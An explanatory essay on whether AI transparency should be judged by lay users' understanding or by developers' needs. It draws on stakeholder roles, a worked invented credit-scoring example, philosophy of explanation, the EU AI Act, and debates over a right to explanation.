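# Whether AI transparency should be judged from the user's perspective or the developer's

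## Transparency, explanation and the people who receive them

AI transparency means giving people information about an AI system: what it is for, what data went into it, how well it works, or why it produced a particular result. Both laws and voluntary standards include transparency requirements. The 2024 draft of *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems*, a standard from the international bodies ISO and IEC, defines transparency as the property that "stakeholders receive relevant information about the system". ISO and IEC published the finished standard in November 2025. A stakeholder may be the engineer who maintains a credit-scoring system or the person a bank turns down because of its score, and the two can learn very different amounts from the same page.

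People therefore disagree about how to judge a transparency requirement, meaning a legal or voluntary duty to disclose something about an AI system. On one view, which sets a user-centred standard, an organisation meets the requirement only if the intended lay readers, both the people who use the system and those affected by its decisions, can understand and use the disclosure. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) supports a similar ideal, calling for information that is honest, suits its recipient in content, style and level of detail, and relates to the behaviour users encounter in the system. Developer-facing documentation consists of technical records, such as model cards, for people who build, integrate or inspect systems.

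Current transparency practices seem to serve specialists better than users. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 policymakers. Among the builders, 53% said current practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 49% of the policymakers and 28% of the users. These figures measure satisfaction rather than comprehension. The survey also had no separate group for people subject to decisions made by someone else's system.

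### Five roles, and the trouble with "user"

The developer is the person or company that builds an AI system or model. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use. The end user operates the system or reads its output. The affected person is the person the system's decisions are about, who may never see the system. A regulator is a public authority that checks whether the others follow the rules.

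Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, matched these roles to a hospital system under development. ("XAI" is explainable AI, the field that designs methods for explaining what AI systems do.) The system predicts, among other things, how much longer an intensive-care patient will need to stay. Clinicians see the prediction with a chart of the five inputs that influenced it most, and decide which patients to move to another ward. Patients don't use the system, but the result affects them. The table shows that case alongside a bank loan and the terms used in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, in force since August 2024.

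| Role | Bank loan | Intensive-care system | Term defined in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Software company | Machine-learning researchers and engineers | Provider |
| Deployer | Bank | Hospital management | Deployer |
| End user | Loan officer | Clinicians | None |
| Affected person | Applicant | Patients | None |
| Regulator | Supervisory authority | Competent authorities | Market surveillance authority, among others |

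One person can hold several roles. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of somebody planning a drive with a phone app, who operates the system, makes the decision and is affected by it. In the paper's loan scenario, different people hold these roles. Counter staff operate the system, senior staff set the rule that turns its output into a decision, and the applicant is only a "decision-subject".

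The word "user" obscures the difference between people who use a system and people affected by its decisions. In ordinary speech, a loan officer uses a credit-scoring system and the applicant does not. Yet *Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) gives credit approval as a case where "a user" needs to know the reason for a decision in order to challenge it, which makes the applicant the user. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) puts an insurer's staff, director and clients into a single community of users.

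The meaning of "user" also mattered in the drafting of the AI Act. In the European Commission's proposal of April 2021, the "user" was the body under whose authority the system runs. Article 13 of that draft was titled "Transparency and provision of information to users", but for a loan the user was the bank, not the applicant. Yesiltuna (2026) reports that the European Parliament replaced "user" with "deployer", partly on the ground that "user" would clash with other laws. Yesiltuna also reports that Parliament's committee on environment and public health wanted to define "end recipients" as well, because patients and doctors differ in what they can do with a medical system, and to give those recipients information of their own. The final Act left that category out. Its definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, mention "affected persons" once, in the definition of AI literacy,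 and never define them.

So when people demand that transparency serve "the user", they may mean the bank, the loan officer or the applicant, and a disclosure that satisfies one of them can be useless to another.

### One refusal, explained three ways

Suppose that the bank's software computes a score as follows:

score = 520 + 4 × (years of account history) − 30 × (missed payments) − 10 × (recent credit applications)

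The bank approves a loan at 560 or above. An applicant has ten years of history, one missed payment and two recent applications:

520 + 40 − 30 − 20 = 510

The applicant is 50 points short, so the bank refuses the application. The example is invented, and many real models are far too large to write on one line, but the example is useful because anyone can check an explanation against it.

An explanation is an account of why a system gave a particular output, or of how it works in general. The formula is an explanation of the second kind. It covers every applicant, and a regulator could see from it that the score does not depend on, say, sex or postcode. It is less convenient for the applicant, who has to do the sum and also needs to know the pass mark of 560, which is not in the formula.

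A feature importance explanation shows how much each input raised or lowered one result. Here the account history contributed +40, the missed payment −30 and the two applications −20. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts explanations of this type among the most common that researchers produce for models already built. The numbers depend on a starting point, which is easy to overlook. The figures above start from 520, the score of someone with no history, no missed payments and no applications. If the starting point is instead a person with fifteen years of history and an otherwise clean record, who scores 580, the same applicant's ten years of history count as −20. The final score is 510 in both cases. An applicant who saw only the first set of numbers might conclude that the missed payment, as the largest minus, was the reason they were refused,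 but without it they would have scored 540 and still been refused. Drawing a conclusion that the explanation does not support is called over-interpretation.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to differ for the result to change. With no missed payment and no recent applications, this applicant would have scored 560, and the bank would have approved the loan. This gives the applicant a goal and requires no arithmetic. However, it leaves out the weights, so the applicant cannot tell whether correcting one of the two faults would have been enough. It would not have been; removing only the applications, for example, gives 530. Other counterfactuals are also true. Thirteen more years of account history would have brought the score to 562 with both faults left in place, and five more years with no missed payment would have brought it to exactly 560.

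All these explanations are faithful, meaning that they correctly describe what produced the output. Baer and colleagues also call this correctness. Faithfulness is independent of clarity. A letter giving low income as the reason for the refusal would be easy to follow but false, since income plays no part in the score, and the applicant could not tell. This problem is general with large models, because the usual methods approximate the model with something simpler, and the recipient cannot check the approximation.

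Weller requires a faithful explanation to be true and not to hide important details. The deployer may still have many faithful explanations to choose from. A bank that wanted to discourage a second attempt, for example, could truthfully mention the thirteen years.

### Measured and reported understanding

If transparency is judged by whether people understand, someone has to check whether they do. Measured understanding is how well people answer questions that have right answers about a system or an explanation. A researcher could ask the applicant whether the bank would have approved the loan without the missed payment, and mark "yes" as wrong. Reported understanding is how well people say they understand, such as by rating the statement "I understand why the bank refused me" from one to five. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) used both, scoring participants' answers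 to six questions about a system that makes recommendations to groups and separately averaging their agreement with two statements about how well they understood it.

The two measures can differ considerably. Baer and colleagues showed 200 people a series of curves, each with a highlighted stretch that supposedly marked what a simulated AI had relied on, and asked them to predict which of two classes the AI would choose. Participants had twenty practice rounds with feedback, then twenty test rounds without it. For some, the highlighting covered exactly the stretch that mattered. For others, the researchers shifted it to cover only 85%, 70% or 55% of that stretch. Average accuracy in the test rounds was 69% with fully correct highlighting and 52.5% with the least accurate highlighting, where guessing would give 50%. Between these two groups, the share who agreed that they understood how the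 AI worked fell only from 59% to 37%.

Studies of understanding can also measure different things. With fully correct highlighting, 23 participants correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 test cases, but only 12 of them could name the pattern that decided the class. The other 11 had either learned to predict without knowing the rule or could not put it into words. An applicant might likewise know that a missed payment hurts their application but not how much. The participants all had degrees and were looking at abstract curves with nothing at stake, so the percentages are weak evidence about bank customers. Readers of any finding about "understanding" still need to check which kind the researchers recorded and what question they asked.

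### Whom a disclosure addresses, tests and serves

People arguing about transparency tend to conflate three questions: who the information is addressed to, whose understanding determines whether it is good enough, and whose interests it serves. Weller distinguishes the audience of an explanation from its beneficiary, which covers the first and third questions. The dispute here is over the second, and its answer does not follow from the other two.

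The final text of the AI Act's Article 13 requires developers of high-risk systems to supply instructions that are "relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers". For systems in Annex III, which include credit scoring, the article applies from 2 December 2027. When a bank uses such a system to assess loan applicants, the bank is the deployer, so the instructions must be comprehensible to the bank. They must also cover known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the rights at risk in a credit decision are largely the applicant's. The applicant therefore benefits from a document that is written for the bank and that they will probably never see. Article 13 does not require applicants to be able to understand the instructions, though one may still think that the law should require this somewhere.

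An affected person can also receive an explanation and understand it perfectly while somebody else benefits. Weller recalls a 1978 experiment in which researchers tried to jump the queue at a library photocopier. Asking without a reason worked 60% of the time. Adding "because I'm in a rush" raised that to 94%, and adding "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, raised it to 93%. The favour was small, and a refused loan matters more than a short wait. Still, Weller reasonably worries that a deployer might give out empty explanations because they soothe people.

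People can also have an interest in limiting how well others understand a system. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may fear applicants will game a score they understand too well. In the invented example, an applicant who knew the formula could delay other credit applications and gain ten points for each one, without becoming more likely to repay.

Auditors, regulators, journalists and consumer groups read some disclosures on the public's behalf. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that the formality these readers need may conflict with the simplicity that end users want. If so, a single document may be unable to meet both needs, and anyone who insists on one has to say why it should prevail.

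Five kinds of evidence bear on whether lay understanding should be the test of transparency. Philosophical arguments address whether people affected by a decision are owed an account they can follow, or only protection from bad decisions. Legal and technical texts establish who must tell what to whom, but they don't show whether anyone understood. Controlled experiments can measure understanding against right answers, but usually with volunteers who have no loan at stake. Interviews and surveys record what people want to know and how well they believe they understand it. Observation of explanations in use, in credit scoring, advertising and hiring, comes closest to the refused applicant's situation, but it is also where the effect of the explanation itself is hardest to isolate.

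## The argument that explainability depends on the audience

Many writers on explainable AI hold that nobody can judge an explanation without knowing whom it is for. If they are right, a rule that merely requires a system to be "explainable" leaves out something essential. The argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation answers a question that somebody asks or might ask.
2. What counts as an adequate answer depends on what that person already knows and what they want to do.
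3. The people who deal with an AI system differ in what they know and in what they want to do.
4. A duty to make a system explainable is therefore incomplete until it names the people to whom the system must be explainable.

The link between explanations and questions comes from the philosophy of science. AI researchers applied it to their own systems in the late 2010s, also drawing on psychology.

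### Why-questions

In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980) defined an explanation as an answer to a why-question. The same words can express different why-questions, so van Fraassen identified each question by three components. The topic, P, is the fact to be explained. The contrast class, X, is the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind, including P itself. The relevance relation, R, specifies the kind of reason the questioner wants, such as a cause, a motive or a function. A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where A is a reason of the kind R specifies. The answer is true if P and A are true and every other member of X is false.

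In a story by van Fraassen, a guest asks why a tower casts such a long shadow over the terrace. The host cites the tower's height and the laws of optics. A maid later says that the host built the tower that high so that its shadow would cover the terrace at every sunset. Physicists explain a shadow's length by the tower's height, not the other way round, but for someone asking about the builder's motive, the shadow explains the height.

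The same analysis applies to the refused loan. The applicant had ten years of account history, one missed payment and two recent applications, and scored 510 against a pass mark of 560. Suppose the applicant's sister, with twenty years of history, one missed payment and no recent applications, scored 570 and got her loan. Suppose also that an engineer is checking a software update, and that the old version ignored recent applications and would have given this applicant 530.

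| | Applicant | Applicant, thinking of the sister | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | The bank refused me | The bank refused me | The software scored this application 510 |
| Contrast class | Refused me, or approved me | Refused me, or refused my sister | A score of 510, or the old version's 530 |
| Relevant reasons | Things I did that lowered my score | Differences between our records | Changes to the program |
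| Answer | One missed payment and two recent applications | Ten fewer years of history and two more recent applications | The update deducts ten points for each recent application |

All three answers are true. The second leaves out the missed payment mentioned in the first because the sister missed a payment too. The engineer's answer would mislead the applicant, who might conclude that the update caused the refusal. The bank would still have refused them under the old version, at 530.

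Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, separates contrastive answers from counterfactual ones. A contrastive answer to "Why was I refused rather than approved?" gives facts about what happened, while a counterfactual answer to "What would have got me approved?" describes a hypothetical. Páez would not call the counterfactual answer an explanation. Most AI researchers do call it one, and an applicant may well want both.

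An applicant may also want a justification for a rule, such as why a missed payment should lower their score by thirty points, and a list of inputs doesn't provide one. In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) make this point about technical explanation methods in general. These methods can show how heavily a model weighs a feature, but anyone who wants that weight justified has to ask the people who trained the model.

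Explanation also depends on what the questioner already believes. Van Fraassen calls the accepted background K and notes that it varies with the questioner and the audience. A why-question arises only if K implies that the topic is true and the alternatives false, and does not rule out every possible answer. If the applicant asks why the bank held their low income against them, a loan officer who knows that the formula ignores income should correct the question instead of answering it. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) points out that a person who can already predict the result from their beliefs has an answer before asking. An engineer who knows the formula, the pass mark and the applicant's record already knows why the bank refused, though they may still wonder why the formula is as it is.

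The weak point in van Fraassen's theory is the relevance relation. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) reports a common complaint that van Fraassen only gives examples of it and never characterises it in general. The theory is so permissive that if someone asks for the events that led up to a fault, even a witch's spell counts as relevant and can be rejected only later, when answers are evaluated. To fix this, the paper defines relevance through causal models, which represent what would change if somebody intervened on one factor. *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) goes further and argues against the whole idea that context helps decide whether an explanatory statement is true.

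The argument that explainability depends on the audience requires only that people ask different questions about the same AI decision, and that an answer to one question may fail to answer another. A philosopher can accept this and still hold that every explanatory statement is true or false regardless of context.

Another doubt is that developers write most of their documentation before anyone has asked them a question. According to *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), though, people explain relative to a contrast case even when there has been no question. A developer who writes that a model is less accurate for people with short credit histories is answering a question that a bank choosing between products would ask. The question also does not have to begin with "why". The philosopher Peter Achinstein, whose theory *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering*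 (2021) summarises, described explaining as an attempt to make someone understand by answering their question, whatever its kind.

### Researchers who explain to themselves

While van Fraassen wrote about science, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) drew on research into how ordinary people explain things to one another. They argued in *Explainable AI* that most AI researchers, including the three of them, were building explanations for themselves rather than for the intended users. They took this argument from the software designer Alan Cooper, who blamed bad software on programmers designing for people like themselves.

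Their evidence was a quick scan of 23 papers on the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. They excluded one because it was a survey of the psychology of explanation, and judged 17 of the others to be on topic. Eleven of the 17 cited no research on how people explain, and only one based its method on such research. Four tested their explanations with people, ten did not, and three had nothing to test. Miller and colleagues call the scan merely illustrative, and it is nearly ten years old. Its measure was also crude, since one paper that scored zero for its use of social science reported its own experiments on how people judge explanations.

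The research they urged on their colleagues is better evidence for the argument. They report that most psychologists and philosophers in the field think all why-questions involve a contrast, even an unspoken one. If a listener wonders why Mr Jones opened the window instead of turning on the air conditioning, "because he was hot" is a poor explanation, since heat would explain either action. People also rarely give or expect a full list of causes. They pick out one or two, favouring abnormal events and human actions. And they treat explanation as conversation, in which a speaker should be relevant and say no more than necessary. A list of two hundred weighted inputs gives a loan applicant far more information than any loan officer would give in person.

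However, people's preferences are a risky guide to what explanations a bank should give them. Miller and colleagues also report that people care more about whether an explanation is useful and relevant than about whether the cited cause is probably true, and that they disproportionately favour simple explanations over likelier ones. A deployer could exploit both tendencies. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018), which itself favours fitting explanations to their audience, asks why one should not offer doctors a "hypnotizing explanation" if the only aim were to make them trust a diagnosis. In a lending example from *Adequate and fair explanations*, an explanation could clear up an applicant's puzzlement and still mislead, for instance by omitting that a white applicant on the same salary would have got the loan.

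### Matching explanations to people

Tomsett and colleagues define interpretability as the degree to which someone gains, and can use, the information a system provides, so nobody can say how interpretable a system is without saying to whom. Their six roles in a loan decision include two that are easy to forget: earlier borrowers, whose records trained the model, and examiners such as auditors.

People in these roles want different things. The applicant wants to challenge the decision or get a better score next time. An earlier borrower may want the lender to delete their records, and may need to know that deletion does not affect some kinds of model until the developer retrains them. An examiner who looks into a complaint months later needs the explanation as it stood when the lender made the decision, so somebody must have stored it or be able to reproduce it exactly.

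Preece and colleagues sort people by why they want an explanation. Developers want to test and debug a system, and theorists want to understand how neural networks work. "Ethicists", a group that includes lawyers, journalists and politicians, want assurance that the system is fair and that someone is accountable for it. Users want help in deciding whether to act on its output. The history that Preece and colleagues recount is a useful test of the argument. The rule-based "expert systems" of the 1970s and 1980s gave their developers something that developers of neural networks lack, a trace of the system's reasoning. Yet the developers often found the traces hard to interpret, and end users understood little of them, because the systems did not reason in a way that human experts recognised.

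Preece and colleagues propose that a single explanation, built in layers, could serve different audiences. Their example is a wildlife-monitoring system. The first layer shows which parts of a photograph led the system to label it "gorilla". The second describes those parts as features of a gorilla, and the third shows that the system does not give the same label to pictures of humans. A developer would look mainly at the first layer and an outside critic at the last. They did not test this design on readers.

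Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, assigns different questions to different roles. The paper starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know every element relevant to explaining it. A system can therefore be opaque to one person and transparent to another. Zednik then takes four questions from David Marr's work in cognitive science: what a system does, why it does it, how it does it, and where in the hardware it does it.

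A bank teller needs to know what the system takes in and puts out, for example that dates of birth must start with the year. The person who makes the decision needs to know that an output of 0.794 means high risk. An examiner has to find out whether the model has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with risk. Engineers ask how the system works, and sometimes where, because they have to change it. According to Zednik, applicants ask why, and the answer lies in facts about their lives, such as a low income, rather than in the program's variables.

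Zednik thinks it is right that applicants get an answer only to "why", because their data belong to them but the program's internal workings belong to the provider. This claim about what people are entitled to doesn't follow from their having different roles. An applicant who suspects that the software counted one credit application twice has a good reason to ask how it reached its total.

Páez reaches a similar view of audiences without relying on van Fraassen, whose theory Páez thinks lacks any objectivity. In science, an explanation must be true. Páez argues that nobody can meet this condition for the individual decisions of a deep neural network, and that designers should aim instead for understanding, which can rest on a simplification. A subway map distorts distances, but it must get the lines, stations and interchanges right to be useful. Likewise, a simplified model of a neural network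 should match the original well, make its limits clear, and be understandable to its intended user. Páez warns against explanations so simple that they lead people into dangerous actions.

How much an explanation should be simplified depends on what its users know and how much time they have. Parole officers, for example, can't be expected to become computer scientists. Yet Páez found that none of the methods in a large 2018 survey of the field came with an experiment on how long people take to understand the result.

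### Does the explanation vary, or only the understanding?

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that whether an account is an explanation depends on how it relates to the thing explained, not on its audience, and that only understanding varies with the reader. Their case rests on four established theories of scientific explanation. In the oldest, explaining an event means deducing it from observed facts and at least one law. For example, magnets attract ferrous metals and someone has brought a magnet near a steel ball, so the ball moves. Adding friction, distances and further laws makes the deduction harder to follow, but it is still a deduction. The other theories appeal to statistical laws, causal processes and mechanisms, and Erasmus and colleagues argue that under each of them an explanation remains an explanation however complex it becomes.

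They apply this to a neural network with 18 layers that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms. A list of every weight and connection, together with the numbers that encode the image and the rule for choosing a grade, is enough to deduce the grade. On this view the list explains the grade, even though hardly anyone could take it in. They use "interpretation" for the separate activity of producing a more understandable explanation from an existing one. By the same reasoning, the bank's formula, its pass mark and the applicant's record explain the refusal, even to an applicant who cannot do the sum.

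They are right that a reader's confusion does not show an account to be false or missing. Van Fraassen's theory leaves room for this, because an answer's dependence on a question doesn't make it a matter of taste. One of van Fraassen's examples concerns a university that admitted a smaller share of women than of men, although each department admitted both at about the same rate. Women more often applied to departments that turned most people away. If Janet applied in history and failed, then "because she applied in history" is a better answer than "because she is a woman", since

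P(rejected | history and woman) = P(rejected | history).

Once the department is known, her sex makes no difference to the probability. Janet's opinion of the two answers doesn't affect this.

A stronger reply to Erasmus and colleagues is that if a law required only an explanation in their sense, a lender using a large neural network could comply by sending each refused applicant millions of weights. If the law is meant to let somebody check or challenge the decision, this achieves nothing unless the recipient can use the weights. The argument's conclusion therefore still holds when "explainable" is replaced with "understandable", because a duty to make decisions understandable is incomplete until it specifies who has to understand them. Erasmus and colleagues come close to granting this, since they think that many calls for "explainability" are really about understandability.

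*Axe the X in XAI* disputes their starting point and argues that the four theories do not apply to deep neural networks. Which side is right makes little difference to the audience argument, but it matters more to a regulator who wants a complete and faithful explanation of a large network. If *Axe the X in XAI* is right, the regulator may never get one.

### Knowledge and goals instead of job roles

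Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, agree that explainability depends on the audience but object to sorting people by role. A "consumer" of a medical model could be a doctor or a patient. Role labels also conflate what someone knows with what they need. A scheme that reserves case-by-case inspection for a model's creators leaves out auditors who want to inspect individual cases but lack the creators' training. A person's needs may also change as they get used to a system, even if their role stays the same.

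Suresh and colleagues describe people's knowledge and needs separately. Knowledge can be formal (learned as theory), instrumental (gained by using tools) or personal (drawn from lived experience), and each kind can concern machine learning, the subject matter of the data, or the wider social setting. Needs divide into long-term goals, shorter-term objectives and immediate tasks. Suresh and colleagues coded 58 papers with this scheme and found that it could describe the people in them consistently. This tested how well the categories fit the literature, but it does not show whether explanations designed with the scheme work any better.

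The loan example shows why it matters to separate what people know from what they want. An engineer who builds credit models and is refused a loan knows a lot about machine learning but wants what any refused applicant wants. An applicant with no technical training may know from family history that banks once refused to lend in their neighbourhood, and may ask about postcodes when the developer had not thought to. Because lay readers can know relevant things that experts don't, a developer can't serve them just by shortening a technical document.

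Different groups can also share a purpose. McDermid and colleagues note that people in separate classes may all want to challenge a prediction. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, concluded from interviews with 18 professionals that stakeholder groups need different explanations only to a limited extent.

A transparency duty must still name an audience, but the rule should describe what those people know and what they are trying to do. "A person without technical training who is deciding whether to contest a refusal" is a far better description than "the user", because a tester could recruit such people and see whether they manage the task. Roles are still useful, because a bank knows who applied but cannot find out what every applicant knows. A role may also carry rights, such as an applicant's right to contest the refusal, which a curious neighbour with the same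 knowledge would not have.

### An audience, but not necessarily users

Every duty to explain may need an audience, but different duties can have different audiences. The argument therefore doesn't show that lay users must be able to understand whatever a transparency requirement produces. The AI Act, for example, requires instructions that deployers can comprehend. That requirement specifies an audience, so it meets the argument in full even if no applicant ever reads the instructions.

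Writers who complain that researchers neglect users rely on a further premise about which audience matters most. Miller and colleagues criticise explanations that fail their intended users, but that criticism does not apply to engineers who build a debugging tool for themselves. Preece and colleagues do not favour any of their four communities, though they call users the most influential because dissatisfied users could cause another "AI winter", a collapse of investment. That is a commercial reason, and a developer who followed it might well put the banks that buy its software ahead of the applicants those banks reject. Putting applicants first requires a moral or legal premise, such as that an institution owes people an explanation of the decisions it makes about them.

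The argument can even count against judging transparency by whether laypeople can understand a document. A document meant to help auditors detect discrimination must contain enough detail to show whether a model has learned to link birthplace with risk, so it is not defective just because an applicant finds it hard to read.

Conceptual argument can expose a gap in a rule's wording and show why researchers should specify the question and the contrast before they test anyone's understanding, but it cannot establish the facts about audiences. Tomsett and colleagues derived their roles from discussing scenarios and reading earlier work, McDermid and colleagues based their list of purposes on experience with developers, industry and regulators, and Zednik inferred what applicants ask from their position. Most refused applicants may want to know which facts counted against them, or they may care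 more about whether the bank had the right data or whether a person looked at the file. Analyzing the word "explanation" cannot settle which.

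## Whether the user's understanding should be the test

A bank can accept that every explanation needs an audience and still ask why refused applicants should be the audience that matters. Mei and colleagues answer that ideal transparency lets people decide for themselves, rationally and confidently, whether an AI system and its decisions are trustworthy. This requires information to be user-appropriate (suited to its recipient), user-centred (related to what users see the system do) and honest, which means true, "as comprehensive as necessary" and free of any intent to deceive by the system's builders or owners. "User-centred" is narrower here than in "user-centred standard", which applies to disclosures on any subject.

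Somebody deciding whether to rely on a chatbot naturally asks whether it is trustworthy. That question matters less to the refused applicant, who has no say in whether the bank relies on its software. The applicant wants to know whether the bank made a mistake and how to get a loan next time. The case for judging transparency by the applicant's understanding therefore needs a better premise than trust. It also has to address a conflict among the three conditions.

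### A clear letter that misleads

A bank that uses the simple scoring formula can meet all three conditions in a short letter. It can tell the applicant that they scored 510, needed 560, and lost 30 points for a missed payment and 20 for two recent credit applications.

Now suppose the bank changes one rule, so that a missed payment costs only 5 points once an applicant has twelve years of account history. This applicant has ten, so the score is still 510 and every word of the letter is still true. The applicant works out what would happen in two years' time, with no further missed payments and no recent applications:

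520 + 48 − 30 = 538

That would mean another refusal, so the applicant gives up on the idea. The software would actually compute

520 + 48 − 5 = 563

and the bank would approve the loan.

The bank could add a sentence about the twelve-year rule. But a large model may behave as though it had thousands of such exceptions, and a letter that listed them all would be accurate but unreadable. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems aren't always easy to reduce to an explanation that suits a layperson. They see the opposite danger in the rationales that a language model writes to accompany a decision, which are easy to read but can differ from what the system actually did.

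The short letter is "as comprehensive as necessary" for an applicant who wants to check that the bank had the right facts, but not for one who is planning when to apply again. Whether the letter is honest in this sense therefore depends on what the applicant should be able to do with it.

### Acting for oneself under an institution

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives the most developed answer to that question in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She argues that people have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which consists of three abilities. Representation means having one's interests count when an institution makes its rules. Agency means being able to plan around the rules, for example by building up the record that lenders look for. Accountability means being able to get mistakes and unfairness put right.

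The argument applies only to institutions in which some people set rules for others, and which people can't realistically avoid because the institutions wield coercive power or control important goods such as credit. Vredenburgh argues that such an institution's power over people is legitimate only if they can follow its rules and correct its errors. One example is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to rate schoolteachers. Its ratings fed into decisions about whom to fire, and teachers could find nobody to explain the firings to them. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain.

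On Vredenburgh's account, an interest supports a right only if the right is necessary to protect it and doesn't burden anyone too much. Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer the objection that explanations are unnecessary because evidence of wrongdoing could be enough for a complaint. In 2012 and 2013, Behm applied for a series of low-skill service jobs. All the applications involved personality tests, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the federal employment regulator. Most people in Behm's position have no lawyer in the family, and they couldn't tell from the word "red" what the test was meant to measure or whether it was relevant to the job. They would need the employer's reasons for using it.

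Vredenburgh therefore asks for two kinds of explanation that AI researchers do not usually build. A *normative* explanation states the relevant rule and the main reasons for it, such as why a missed payment should lower a borrower's score by thirty points. A *causal* explanation identifies what generally produces the result the rule rewards, such as which habits make borrowers more likely to repay. Neither describes how the software reached one applicant's score. Kolářová and Schmude (2026) agree in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people who want to contest a decision need its rationale, not only an account of how the system works.

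An explanation is useless or harmful to an applicant if it is false or if the applicant can't follow it, but tailoring a full explanation to each person would cost institutions too much. Vredenburgh therefore proposes that institutions describe their rules at a high level and that people have access to free experts and advocates who help them use the description.

A high-level description of a system can be enough for people to challenge its decisions, as an Australian welfare scheme shows. The government used an algorithm that spread people's yearly income evenly over the year and sent them debt notices if the resulting figure was too high for the benefits they had received. If a worker earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, the algorithm would assign them 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those in which they had rightly claimed benefits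 for having no income. Once public campaigns had explained the general method, people could dispute their debts without knowing more about how the system had handled their own case.

Experts whose help is free can explain what users can't work out for themselves. Vredenburgh gives the example of a pilot programme in Indiana that automated decisions on welfare eligibility. A state senator complained that people denied for "failure to cooperate" used to be able to ring their caseworker and find out which paper or signature was missing, but now had nobody to call.

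Some critics would reject any simplified description. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* argues that after-the-fact explanations become less reliable as models grow more complex, and can create misplaced trust. It concludes that a right to explanation is feasible only where the model itself is interpretable. Vredenburgh partly agrees, arguing that when a high-stakes decision distributes harms or entitlements, the right to explanation rules out opaque procedures that leave people no chance to learn how to comply. When it distributes benefits, a more abstract explanation may be enough.

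This argument supports judging transparency by the applicant's understanding, but allows that understanding to depend on expert help. If applicants may rely on an expert, they don't have to understand the bank's disclosure on their own, but they must be able to use it with help that is actually available. Vredenburgh's argument would not support a law that let banks write for experts but gave applicants no access to one.

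The right to an explanation can also be based on trust. In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge reject the idea that informed consent is complete once a person has agreed, particularly when a company later uses their data for another purpose. For the refused applicant, trust is probably a weaker basis than self-advocacy, since people who need a loan have little choice about consenting.

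### Who writes the disclosure

A more practical argument for the user's perspective is that users don't write the disclosures. Mei and colleagues describe an imbalance of power in which owners, developers and deployers, but not lay users, choose how to be transparent. The aims that Mei and colleagues list for deployers include getting more people to use a system and leading users into some action, whereas users want to understand the system's logic and judge whether it is trustworthy.

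A deployer can pursue its own aims without lying. Mei and colleagues describe how a company might appear open while telling people nothing useful, by overloading them with details such as a model's hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. Developers may do much the same without bad intent, because they write down what they would want to know themselves. Either practice could explain why builders were more satisfied than users in the survey by Smith and colleagues.

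Requiring that lay readers understand a disclosure would prevent overload. But a bank could still choose convenient facts that anybody can understand, such as that thirteen more years of account history would have secured the loan. So the argument from self-interest supports both a comprehension test and having somebody outside the bank decide what the letter must cover.

### Recent arguments against a right to explanation

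Several philosophers have recently questioned whether people have a general right to explanation. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) consider three versions of this right: a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on the idea that public power needs public justification, and a right to a higher-level account of a whole automated system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure what its defenders want. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable decisions in science policy.

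Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but think such cases are too rare to support something as weighty as a right. Rarity seems a poor reason to reject the right. Most criminal convictions are presumably sound, but people still have good reason to want a right of appeal, because nobody knows in advance which convictions are unsound. A refused applicant likewise doesn't know in advance whether the refusal was justified. The objection has more force when explanations are hard to produce, as they may be for a large model, than when software can print the reasons with every refusal.

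Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, challenge Vredenburgh's premise. They argue that to serve self-advocacy, an explanation must be reliable (it tracks the truth) and verifiable (others can check it independently). In "open-ended" settings, where decision-makers have to discover the right criteria and can't set them in advance, both requirements conflict with accuracy. Requiring full explanations there would make decisions worse, so self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to explanation. They allow that people sometimes still have a claim to a full explanation on grounds of legality, fairness or trust.

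How much this affects the loan example depends on the software. The invented formula uses criteria set in advance, so the bank can state them and an auditor can check them. Choosing a researcher for a new field seems more open-ended, since the employer may recognise a good candidate without having been able to describe one beforehand. A credit model that finds its own patterns in past loans is somewhere in between, because the bank knows that it wants borrowers who repay but not what identifies them.

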